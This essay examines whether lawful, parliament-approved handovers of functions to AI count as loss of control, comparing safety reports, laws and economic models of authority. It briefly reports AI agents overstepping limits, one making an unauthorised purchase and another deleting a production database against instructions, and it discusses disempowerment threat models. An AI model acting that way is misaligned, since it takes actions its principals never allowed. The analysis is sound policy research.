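# Defining human loss of control when every handover of authority was sanctioned

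## What a sanctioned handover is, and what current definitions of loss of control say about it

In AI safety research, and increasingly in law, "loss of control" means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most of the writing on it is about disobedient systems, which hide what they do, copy themselves onto other machines or resist shutdown. A similar-looking situation can arise without any system breaking a rule, if governments and firms openly pass decisions to AI systems, one lawful step at a time, until people decide rather little for themselves. Whether that is also a loss of control depends on what "control" means, and current definitions differ on this or leave it open.

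### An invented state and its four handovers

In this invented case, a parliamentary democracy hands four kinds of decision to AI systems over eight years. In the first year, a system starts deciding who gets disability, housing and unemployment payments, and how much each person gets. In the third year, another system starts choosing, minute by minute, which power stations run and at what output. In the sixth year, software starts deciding whether the air-defence network fires at an incoming object. In the eighth year, an AI system takes over drafting the annual budget from the finance ministry, and Parliament votes on the draft.

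Every step is lawful and public. The government publishes a review of the risks, Parliament debates it and votes, and the system receives a written mandate that sets out what it may decide and within what limits. No system exceeds its mandate, and a statute lets Parliament revoke any of the four handovers at any time.

The case deliberately leaves four facts open: whether Parliament has ever used the statute, whether any current employee could run the grid by hand, whether the members who vote on the budget understand how the system arrived at it, and whether the payments go where the public would want them to go. Without these facts, we can't tell whether the case counts as loss of control under several of the definitions below.

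*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an opposite case. OpenAI's agent Operator, told only to find the cheapest option, made a purchase without asking the user. No one had authorised that purchase, whereas every decision in the invented state falls within a mandate that Parliament voted for.

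A *function* is a recurring kind of decision that society depends on, such as dispatching electricity or deciding benefit claims. Letting software settle every claim hands over a function, while letting it settle one awkward claim does not. A *sanctioned handover* is the transfer of a function to an AI system with the approval of the body entitled to give it. *Delegation* means letting another decide while keeping the right to take the decision back. On paper, all four invented handovers are delegations, because the statute preserves Parliament's right to undo them.

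"Sanctioned" describes only how the transfer came about. After a sanctioned transfer, people could have full command of the function or none.

### The International AI Safety Report

Other authors most often borrow their definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task. The 2026 edition defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more such systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, from 2025, had "no clear path to regaining control" in place of the words about cost. The change helps with a case like the invented one because a ministry could estimate the cost of retraining a few hundred grid engineers, while it is hard to judge from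 outside whether a clear path exists.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording and bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The paper favours this definition because it narrows the field to catastrophic cases. But it adds in a footnote that irreversible scenarios will not always end in catastrophe, and that some may end in the complete and indefinite marginalisation of humanity. On that reading, a calm, prosperous and permanent handover could count as loss of control.

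The other half of the definition is harder to meet because "anyone's" is so broad. A system that obeys only its manufacturer is still under somebody's control, however little say the public has. In the invented state, Parliament has its statute and the ministries check each system against its mandate, so at first sight somebody is in control of everything. The 2026 report also lists three factors that loss of control requires: AI systems capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The invented state gives its systems plenty of opportunity. The report includes energy grids among its examples of critical environments, and it counts a system's permissions (its authorisations to take particular actions) as something that raises the risk. But nothing in the story shows a harmful propensity.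 In this scheme, authorisation makes a loss of control easier to bring about but is not part of what loss of control is.

A footnote in the 2026 report also excludes the case. It limits the discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and sets aside *passive* loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it "for decision-making or other important societal functions". It refers readers to a section on human autonomy, where similar scenarios are "partly discussed", but that section is mostly about individuals. Its evidence includes clinicians whose unaided ability to detect tumours fell by about 6% after some months of AI-assisted diagnosis, and an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings are relevant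 to what might happen to a benefits office, but neither deals with a parliament that has stopped writing its own budget.

The 2025 edition is more detailed and defines control as the "ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and adjust or halt its behaviour" when the system acts in unwanted ways. It describes two forms of the passive scenario, and both begin when people delegate important decisions. In one, the decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or for anyone to have a reason to attempt it. In the other, people stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and no rule requires oversight. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. Air defence could fit the first form, since an engagement may be over before an officer has read the screen, and benefit claims could fit the second.

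If control is an *ability* to oversee and halt, as defined a page earlier, then an official who could check the benefits system but has stopped bothering has not lost control. Only the first of the two forms, where the decisions outrun any possible oversight, is a loss in that sense. The authors count both, which suggests that they care about whether people exercise oversight as well as whether they could, but they do not work this out, and they remark that passive scenarios have had "particularly limited study". They also concede that the field has no standard terminology for any of this.

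The passive description does not mention authorisation, either as a requirement or as an excuse, which matters for the invented case. The 2025 text comes closer than any other official document to covering a sanctioned handover, but the next edition's loss-of-control section left out the passive half.

### The European code and the American bills

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, makes loss of control one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. The Code defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, power-seeking and several other possible sources of such risks, all of which are behaviors or properties of a model. But the definition itself doesn't require a model to misbehave, and humans could lose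 the ability to shut one down simply by coming to depend on it.

So the invented state might qualify, depending on whether Parliament has the "ability" to revoke. The statute gives it the right to do so, but the case leaves open the facts that would settle whether it is able to. The words "a model" cause a further difficulty. Suppose the grid operator can switch off its dispatch model in an afternoon, but only by switching on a rival supplier's model, because the last human shift retired two years ago. Humans would keep the ability to shut down each model they used, but the dispatch function would never return to them. Definitions that take the single model as their unit will tend to miss this, and both the European code and the Safety Report take individual AI systems as theirs. They also cover only general-purpose AI, so if the invented state bought a specialised optimiser for its grid,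 neither definition would apply to that handover.

The code is also an odd fit because it is meant for companies. Providers of general-purpose models may sign it, according to the European Commission's page on the *GPAI code of practice*, and those that sign must then assess loss of control. The code does not cover a parliament that delegates its air defence.

The scope of the code's wording is disputed. Stix and colleagues point to a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Under a literal reading of the code, the company had lost the ability to "reliably direct" the agent. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such accidents, since a systemic risk under the code must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. Their interpretation seems right, but the code's literal wording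 still applies more readily to a deleted database than to eight years of orderly handover.

In the United States, the relevant texts treat loss of control as a kind of incident. California's Senate Bill 53, which is law, lists it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. A federal text dated July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), also lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, along with theft of a model's weights and a model's use of deception against its own developer. The invented handovers are hard to call incidents, because each was a vote followed by years in which the system did what the vote allowed. A neighbouring definition in the federal text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which shows fairly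 clearly that the drafters did not have a government's own lawful choices in mind as the danger.

The fullest American definition is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Senate referred to its commerce committee. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, and in the text that U.S. Congress publishes, the first item under that heading is a loss-of-control scenario. Stix and colleagues quote the definition of such a scenario in full. It has seven limbs, any one of which is enough. A system

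- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints "without authorization";
- operates "beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators;
- pursues goals different from the intended ones;
- undermines people's means of overseeing it or switching it off;
- or "otherwise" acts unpredictably, in a way that harms humanity.

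None of these describes the invented state. The first six compare what a system does with what somebody set it to do, and in the invented case the two always match. The seventh is looser, but "otherwise" ties it to the kind of misbehaviour listed before it, and a benefits system that follows its mandate exactly for eight years is predictable.

### Definitions from researchers

The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorised constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to a safe condition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes this wording with approval, along with a policy practitioner's complaint that the term remains "poorly defined to date". Under this definition, there is no loss of control unless the system breaches its authorised limits, however helpless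 the operator becomes.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that control fails when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. It takes this from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control. Under *explicit* control, a system follows orders literally. Under *implicit* control, it applies common sense to them, and under *intention-based* control, it models what the person wants. Under *delegated* control, it acts without waiting for orders, based on its own view of what people would approve of. The paper reports Yampolskiy's view that handing all decisions to AI systems in this last way would itself be a loss of control, because the systems would no longer follow human commands or intentions.

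That comes close to judging sanctioned handovers directly. But Yampolskiy's "delegated control" is narrower than delegation in the ordinary sense used above, and the invented systems, each working to a written mandate, are not obviously instances of it. Uuk and colleagues also leave the case unjudged, because they exclude delegated control from their analysis, saying that it raises distinct safety challenges. They list the omission of "passive and delegated loss-of-control pathways" among the study's limitations.

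### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to get around the disagreement by looking at the scenarios people describe as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that could reasonably fall under at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They then rated each scenario on two measures. *Severity* is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory", which includes stopping both the AI system and the damage it has started.

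This gives three degrees. *Deviation* covers harm that is small and easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. The threshold between the first two is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a United States government assessment of which events count as national. The top of the scale, $550 trillion, represents existential catastrophe. Eight of the twelve scenarios fell in the middle band and four at the top.

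The invented state does not register on this scheme, because persistence measures the difficulty of stopping harm and the story as told contains no harm. The difficulty of taking a function back counts only if the system is doing damage in the meantime. Nor are severity and persistence independent in practice, since the scheme uses the same dollar estimate for both, on the ground that they were nearly equivalent for its twelve scenarios. That may be so for pandemics and blackouts, but severity and persistence would differ for a handover that is very hard to undo and harms nobody.

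Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states in one footnote that human disempowerment is out of scope "due to its uncertain nature", and in another that it considers only negative outcomes. It does cover something like the invented state under a different name. Its summary describes a "human-led trajectory" in which developers and deployers deliberately put highly capable systems into high-stakes settings with wide permissions. The full report counts military uses and critical national infrastructure among those settings, so two of the four handovers fit. The result is a "state of vulnerability", in which a single misaligned act or plain malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Until such a trigger arrives, loss of control is at most "suspended". On this account, the invented state could go on like that for a century and still not have lost control.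 Yet Stix and colleagues also allow that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which control was lost, which is hard to reconcile with an account that requires a trigger.

### Applying the definitions

The table gives a verdict for each definition on the invented case as it stands, with the open facts still open.

| Definition | Does the invented case count? | What decides it |
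|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Yes, as passive loss of control, if oversight has lapsed or become impossible | Decisions "too opaque, complex, or fast" to oversee; people trusting and no longer checking |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Open on the wording; the discussion leaves it out | "outside of anyone's control"; "extremely costly or impossible"; the footnote limiting the section to active scenarios |
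| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Open, model by model | "ability"; "a model" |
| California's SB 53, as Stix and colleagues report it | Probably not | "incidents" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | "without authorization"; "beyond the scope intended" |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No | "diverges from authorised constraints" |
| Uuk and colleagues | Not judged | "predict or steer", asked of developers; delegated pathways excluded |
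| Apollo's three degrees | No; at most a "state of vulnerability" | Severity and persistence of harm; disempowerment out of scope |

The definitions that plainly exclude sanctioned handovers do so for different reasons. Apollo's ties loss of control to harm. The senators' bill and the Institute's definition require a departure from what somebody authorised, so a wider mandate leaves fewer acts that can count as loss of control. Suppose the hypothetical Parliament, pleased with its budget system, replaces the mandate with a single sentence telling the system to tax and spend as it judges best. Hardly anything the system does with public money could then breach its instructions, so under these definitions the risk of losing control of the budget would fall almost to nothing. These definitions cover whether systems follow instructions, and they take for granted that somebody is still deciding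 what those instructions are.

Legal definitions may omit sanctioned handovers for practical reasons. A regulator who wants incident reports needs an event that an engineer can recognise and date, and it would make little sense to require a company to file a report because a legislature had passed a law. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the drafters think such handovers are harmless or leave control intact. It does mean that the texts cannot settle whether a sanctioned handover can be a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that existing work describes the loss without defining control itself, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

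### Gradual disempowerment

The main account that covers a case like this one is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without any AI system seizing power or any coordinated power-seeking by AI. In its account, large systems such as markets and governments at present satisfy what people want fairly well, which the paper calls alignment, but nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems aligned through explicit acts such as voting and choosing what to buy and, less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both of these influences weaken, and outcomes may drift from what people want. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards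 more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also aggravates trouble in the others, since money can buy influence over policy and policy can make money. If the drift goes far enough, especially across all the systems together, humans end up disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which the paper regards as an existential catastrophe.

The second claim bears most on the invented state. Before the handovers, a government that wanted to treat claimants cruelly needed thousands of caseworkers willing to do it. The grid needed engineers, who could strike, and air defence needed officers, who could refuse to fire. None of these people had a formal veto, and no review that Parliament published would have listed their reluctance as a safeguard. Parliament voted on who should make certain decisions, but when these people left it also lost that check,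 without ever voting to give it up. On this account, a series of lawful approvals can reduce human influence even if each system does what its mandate requires. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this.

The gradual disempowerment thesis was not built to classify single cases, though, and it fits this one loosely. The disempowerment it describes is global and permanent, and one state with four automated functions is neither. It sets no threshold at which a particular function or country counts as lost, though it does separate people who stay rich while their influence shrinks from people who can no longer meet basic needs. Much of the argument is also a forecast that competition will drive adoption and that institutions will drift once they no longer need people. Readers can reject that forecast and still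 agree that, if gradual disempowerment happened, people would have lost control.

The concept requires that people be unable to influence outcomes. It sets no condition about who holds the right to decide or whether a parliament agreed. In the invented state, Parliament keeps all its rights, including the right to revoke all four handovers at any time after the last vote. Anyone who says that it has nonetheless lost control must mean something other than those rights by "control".

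## The right to decide and who in fact decides

"Control" can also mean *de facto* control, the actual ability to determine the decision. *De jure* control is the recognised right to make a decision or overrule it. In the invented state, the statute gives Parliament de jure control over all four functions, but whether it has de facto control over any of them depends on the open facts.

A right to decide is recognised if the courts, officials and other bodies concerned would treat its holder's decision as the valid one. The holder needn't be competent or popular, and may never have used the right, so reading the law or the contract is usually enough to find out who has de jure control. Roughly, people have de facto control over a decision if they would get a different result if they tried.

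"A different result" is too weak a condition. A finance minister who can't follow the AI system's draft budget can still change it by striking out a line at random, but she can't get the budget she would have preferred, because she doesn't know which line to strike. So de facto control must mean the ability to steer a decision towards what one wants, within what is feasible. This ability comes in degrees, and people keep it even while they don't use it.

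Either kind of control can exist without the other. When a ransomware gang encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital keeps all its rights over them, but the gang, which has none, decides whether anyone can read them. The company that supplies the benefits system might also use updates that no official examines to decide how the system treats borderline claims, although no law gives the company a say.

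### Weber on being obeyed

Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He defined *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of persons will obey a command with a given content. Neither definition includes a right to decide. A general whose troops have deserted still holds his commission but has almost no Herrschaft. In Weber's account, rights matter because people believe in them. Under what he called rational or legal authority, people obey someone because they accept as valid the rules that put that person in charge.

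In the invented state, Parliament might order the grid operator to dispatch by hand from Monday. If none of the operator's staff know how, they will not carry out the order, however loyal they are, and on Weber's measure Parliament has no control in this respect.

Weber's concept is too narrow to cover the budget case, though. His chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination* states that the definition does not cover every way of exercising power or influence over others. A system that drafts a budget commands nobody, but it might still determine nearly all public spending if members vote for whatever it drafts.

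Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, draws on Weber to propose a framework for companies that use AI agents. He argues that these agents shift leverage to whoever sets their objectives and permissions, rather than removing power relations from the firm. He also proposes a score for how far a firm's documented authority diverges from its practice, estimated partly by comparing decision logs with the official rules. He has not tested the score, but the idea is sound because such a divergence leaves traces that an auditor could look for.

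### Aghion and Tirole's model

Weber's distinction doesn't explain how a right loses its effect in an organisation where everyone obeys. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) give an explanation based on information. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. These terms correspond closely to de jure and de facto control.

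In the model, a principal (a boss, or here a parliament) and an agent face several possible projects that look identical at first. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b. For each of them, at least one project would be very bad, so neither will pick blindly. Each investigates and learns either all the payoffs or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Investigating takes effort, and the effort needed rises steeply as the probability of success approaches one.

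The principal has formal authority throughout. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it because their preferences overlap. His favourite gives her αB on average, where α, the *congruence* between their preferences, is above zero and at most one. Approving is therefore better for her than guessing or doing nothing, which yields zero. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

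The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. The table works this out for two invented pairs of values.

| What happens | Probability | E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | E = 0.05, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and picks her favourite | E | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Principal approves the agent's favourite | (1 − E)e | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Nobody is informed and nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

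The agent goes from deciding one case in five to nine in ten, while the formal right to decide stays with the same holder. An auditor who checked only who was entitled to decide would find no difference.

Aghion and Tirole write that a rise in the agent's real authority "results in a loss of control for the principal", even though the principal keeps every right and nobody breaks a rule. This loss can leave her better or worse off. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, where E and e are the probabilities that she and the agent are informed, B is her benefit from her preferred project, and α is the probability that the agent's preferred project is also hers. Suppose she is informed 5% of the time instead of 60%, and the agent 95% of the time instead of 50%. If α is 0.9, she gains by deciding less, because her expected benefit rises from 0.78B to 0.86B. If α is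 0.3, it falls from 0.66B to 0.32B.

The model also explains how E might fall from 0.6 to 0.05 without anyone deciding that it should. The principal's benefit from looking a little harder is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, this is 0.55B when the agent is informed half the time and only about 0.15B when he is informed 95% of the time, so a sensible principal with a better agent will check less. Aghion and Tirole list several other things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and two of them match the invented handovers. One is overload, which fits the large number of benefit claims. A principal responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each, and ends up approving projects she would have rejected had she known more. The other is urgency, which fits air defence. The sooner a project loses its value, the less she investigates, and if she trusts the agent enough she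 approves without checking at all.

Real authority in this sense differs slightly from de facto control, because (1 − E)e measures how often the agent's choice goes through, and E can be low for different reasons. Checking may be easy for the principal, who doesn't bother, like the official who has stopped looking at benefit claims. Or checking may have become so difficult that she couldn't get E above 0.05 if she tried. The agent decides nine cases in ten either way, but the principal has lost an *ability* only in the second case. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much effort checking would take her, which can't be learned from approval records.

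### Where the model fits AI badly

The paper's main trade-off depends on the agent's motivation. The agent works harder at finding projects if he expects to get his way, so close supervision discourages him and the principal may gain by checking less. An AI system doesn't propose fewer budgets because a committee is checking them. Its supplier might invest less in a product that customers kept overruling, but that effect is weaker and slower. Without the effect on motivation, the principal's remaining reason to leave the agent alone is that checking takes effort.

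The effect may survive in the people who work alongside the system. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a paper on how firms should organise work around AI, reports a model in which a firm may decline to hand decisions to a better-performing AI system because its employees would then put less effort into their own judgement. The paper cites Aghion and Tirole but uses their terms differently, associating the system's superior information with formal authority and the worker's judgement with real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority is a right that somebody allocates, and information gives the agent real authority.

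The model also assumes that the principal knows roughly how congruent the agent's preferences are with hers (α). Her approval is reasonable because α is above zero, but Aghion and Tirole mention that α might be very negative in some circumstances. Someone approving an AI system's proposals may have no good estimate of α, and may learn more about it only by doing the checking that the system was meant to save.

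The basic model also assumes that an informed principal can overrule the agent without difficulty and that doing nothing is safe. Neither assumption holds for the electricity grid. A parliament could know exactly what it wanted and have nobody able to carry it out, and refusing every dispatch plan would cause a blackout. Because the model attributes all of the principal's loss to ignorance, it probably understates how much a real principal could lose.

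The basic model also leaves out time. It holds fixed how hard it is to get informed, whereas a ministry that hasn't drafted a budget for ten years will find it harder to check one. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds a scenario around this problem. Institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow, the people who had it leave, and rebuilding it becomes too expensive. Eventually people "retain voting rights and formal authority" while the real decisions are made elsewhere. Sahoo doesn't use Aghion and Tirole's model, and his evidence is his own simulations, so the paper describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show that it operates.

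Aghion and Tirole's basic model may understate the value of formal authority to an uninformed principal. They explain in a footnote that it becomes entirely useless to her only because, in that model, she would accept any project the agent proposed. If one of the realistic projects would hurt her and the agent can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out, so her right to refuse gets her information even though she starts with none.

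This depends on what the paper calls *hard* information, which the other party can verify, and not on *soft* information, which amounts to a suggestion. An AI system's explanation of its own proposal may look like hard information without being verifiable. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a proposal for organising research that involves AI, notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems. It regards a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the approval may become a formality, and the person who signs may be blamed for something they couldn't control.

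### Other papers that apply the idea to AI

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, uses the distinction without the equations. Park argues that when an AI system proposes both the options and their framing, it can acquire real authority even though managers still sign everything off. Power over which options reach the person who chooses is called *agenda control*. Park also adds the vendor, which the original model lacks. A company that buys a commercial model can change its prompts and workflows, but not the values that the vendor trained into it. The company therefore hands judgement to a system whose limits another company sets, which Park calls *stacked delegation*.

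Park tested how tight those limits are with 20 management scenarios, each offering two options, to see whether a system would change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Meta's Llama was substantially less able to do so after alignment training than before. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but Park couldn't compare versions from before and after training, so he can't be certain that training caused their rigidity. The experiments tested only what the systems recommend. They don't show that managers follow the recommendations, and a manager who ignores them loses no control.

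In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Park's result is about congruence. If the model's priorities come from its vendor, then α depends on decisions that the company neither made nor observed. It may therefore be misleading to say that real authority has passed to "the AI", because some of it may have passed to the vendor's staff. In the invented state, Parliament would still have lost de facto control over the function, but humans in general might not have.

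*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on the same economic literature and treats an AI system as a member of the organisation. Older theories fixed the division of authority in advance, but here a rule continuously adjusts the system's delegated authority as the organisation learns about its performance. Under such a rule, the division between human and machine decisions could change every week without a new vote, and whoever wrote the rule would have power over who decides what.

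### Rights that are lent

Aghion and Tirole also analyse the case in which the principal gives the agent the formal right to decide and can no longer overrule him. They call this delegation, a word used here for the four handovers, in which Parliament can take the decision back. *Alienation* is a better word for giving up the right itself, with no power to reclaim it.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that the right to decide can be transferred inside a firm at all. A boss can promise a division manager the final say on hiring but still overturn the next appointment, and no court will stop it. In their account, formal authority always stays at the top, and subordinates have decision rights only on loan. The boss can transfer the right for good only by selling the division.

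A subordinate can have only a promise that the boss finds worth keeping. In the model, the two play a game that repeats indefinitely. The subordinate looks for good projects because the boss has promised to approve whatever he brings. Sometimes he brings one that benefits him but costs the boss money, and the boss is tempted to refuse. Refusing saves the money once, but the subordinate then stops trying. The boss keeps the promise as long as the future value of the subordinate's effort exceeds that one saving. When it doesn't, the boss breaks the promise and takes back the decision.

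The four handovers are all loans in this sense, so Parliament still owns the rights it lent, but the economists haven't shown that it can use them. The boss in their model can always take back a right, and holds back only because she would lose the subordinate's goodwill. Parliament would lose no goodwill by overruling a benefits system, but it might hold back because nobody else can process the claims. The model doesn't cover that case, since its boss can always do without a given project.

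### Royal assent

The British monarch still has the right to reject bills, but that right has long had no practical effect. A bill passed by Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it, and no monarch has refused since March 1708, when Queen Anne withheld assent from a bill to raise a militia in Scotland. Even that refusal was arguably her ministers' decision. They had advised it because a French fleet was on its way to Scotland with the Stuart claimant to the throne, and they feared that the militia would side with him.

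Over the same centuries, monarchs assented to laws that reduced their own powers. William III refused a bill limiting each Parliament to three years in 1693, then accepted a similar one the following year. In 2011 Elizabeth II assented to the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which took away the Crown's ancient power to dissolve Parliament. In both cases, the monarch losing power sanctioned the transfer. Elizabeth had the same legal right to refuse as William, but using it on her own initiative would have caused a constitutional crisis that she would almost certainly have lost.

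The absence of refusals does not prove that a right to refuse has no force. In 1783 George III wanted to stop a bill reforming the government of India. He let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as his enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it, so he never had to refuse assent. Aghion and Tirole warn of a similar problem with measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, since a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. The record of royal assent shows no refusal in either 1783 or 2011, but the monarch's influence was much greater in 1783.

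The British case also departs from the model. Elizabeth II could read the 2011 bill and ask her prime minister about it every week. Her right to decide had little effect because the army, the courts, the civil service and the public would have sided with her ministers against her. Parliament could be in the same position even if it understood everything its AI systems did.

### The emperor and the shoguns

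From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns, who were hereditary military rulers, governed Japan from Edo. The emperor in Kyoto kept his throne and formally appointed each shogun. Nobody disputed his formal position, but he had almost no say in government. In 1615 the shogunate issued a code instructing him to devote himself chiefly to learning. In 1627 the shogunate cancelled honours that Emperor Go-Mizunoo had granted to senior monks, and the emperor abdicated two years later.

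Because nobody had abolished the emperor's position, others could use it later. In the late eighteenth century Matsudaira Sadanobu, who headed the shogunate's own council, described the shogun's rule as something the imperial court had entrusted to him. This justified the shogunate, but it also implied that the court could take the power back. In 1858 the shogunate asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and signed it even though he refused. Its enemies could now say that it had defied the sovereign.

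In November 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned the government to the throne, probably hoping to keep a leading role in the next one. In January 1868 a coalition led by the domain of Satsuma seized the palace and declared imperial rule restored, in the name of the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji. When fighting broke out later that month, the coalition's troops carried the emperor's banner. This made the shogun's men rebels, and some of their allies changed sides or shut their gates to them. The shogunate fell within months.

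Most of the power went to leading samurai from Satsuma and its ally Chōshū, who governed in the emperor's name for decades. The formal right decided who could claim to rule lawfully, but the coalition had its own army before it had the emperor on its side. The right could do little alone. Emperor Go-Daigo took back personal rule when an earlier shogunate fell in 1333, but within three years he lost it to Ashikaga Takauji, a general who had helped him win it.

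This history makes it hard to say when a loss of control is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a survey of routes to catastrophe, hold that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. An observer of Japan in 1750 could reasonably have said that the emperor had no such means, but would have been wrong, at least about the office. In the invented state, a revocation statute that no one could use today might be useful to a later parliament if it had trained engineers or could borrow them from a neighbouring country.

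The emperor's right had an effect in 1868 because it changed what other people did, including garrison commanders who had to choose which side to let in. The comparison is limited because Parliament would also need to control software, which acts on instructions from whoever holds its credentials. A vote to revoke the handover would affect the dispatch system only if the credential holders chose to act on it, or if someone had built the system to take orders from Parliament.

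## Whether authorising a transfer can itself be a way of losing control

A defender of the invented state's four handovers could concede that a vote to revoke them might come to nothing, and still deny that Parliament ever lost control. Her argument would have three premises:

1. The body entitled to approve each transfer approved it.
2. To authorise a transfer is to exercise control.
3. Nobody loses control by exercising it.

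It would follow that Parliament lost no control. Critics of the handovers have reason to take this argument seriously. Legislatures often delegate work, and a country that lets its central bank set interest rates has made a policy choice. If such choices could count as losing control, somebody other than the legislature would have to judge which of its decisions were real.

### What the votes approved

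The first premise is true of the invented state by stipulation, since Parliament voted on every handover. But members vote for a transfer as it is described to them. Nobody told them that caseworkers who might refuse to carry out a cruel policy were a safeguard, because nobody had thought of them that way. Parliament therefore approved the transfer without choosing to give up the safeguard, just as someone who gives an old coat to charity with a ring forgotten in the pocket has not chosen to give away the ring.

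Every law has consequences that legislators didn't foresee, and these don't make the vote invalid. A parliament that approves a motorway has authorised it, even if the traffic turns out worse than forecast. But validity is a matter of de jure control, and a valid vote is poor evidence of de facto control if parliament didn't examine the effects of what it approved.

The best defence of the second premise is that choosing who decides is often the most effective way of deciding. A minister who insisted on settling benefit claims herself would get through a few hundred a year and have no influence on the rest. By appointing officials and giving them rules, she can influence every claim.

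Authorising a transfer preserves control only if the person doing it can tell a good appointment from a bad one. The AI Impacts wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) includes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and interviews, work trials and references can't show him which applicants have his interests at heart. Nobody disputes his right to appoint a manager, but he might do about as well by choosing at random.

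Parliament was probably better placed than the child when it approved the benefits system, because officials could have tested the software on old claims whose correct outcome they knew. A national budget has no known correct answers to test against. The premise also gets weaker if officials use the systems already in place to prepare the next vote. If an AI system wrote the risk review for the budget handover, members who relied on it exercised less control than the members who voted in the first year.

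### Acts that use up the power behind them

On 11 December 1936 Edward VIII used his power as king to give royal assent to the Act that ended his own reign. Similarly, someone who spends her last ten pounds exercises control over her money and then has none left to control. So the third premise is true if it means that people have control when they exercise it, but false if it means that they must still have it afterwards.

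Most exercises of control leave the person still in control. Some give control up, and these are cases of alienation, because the person can't take it back by their own decision. A minister who delegates claims to her officials can take them back herself. After Edward VIII abdicated, he could have returned to the throne only if Parliament had chosen to pass another Act.

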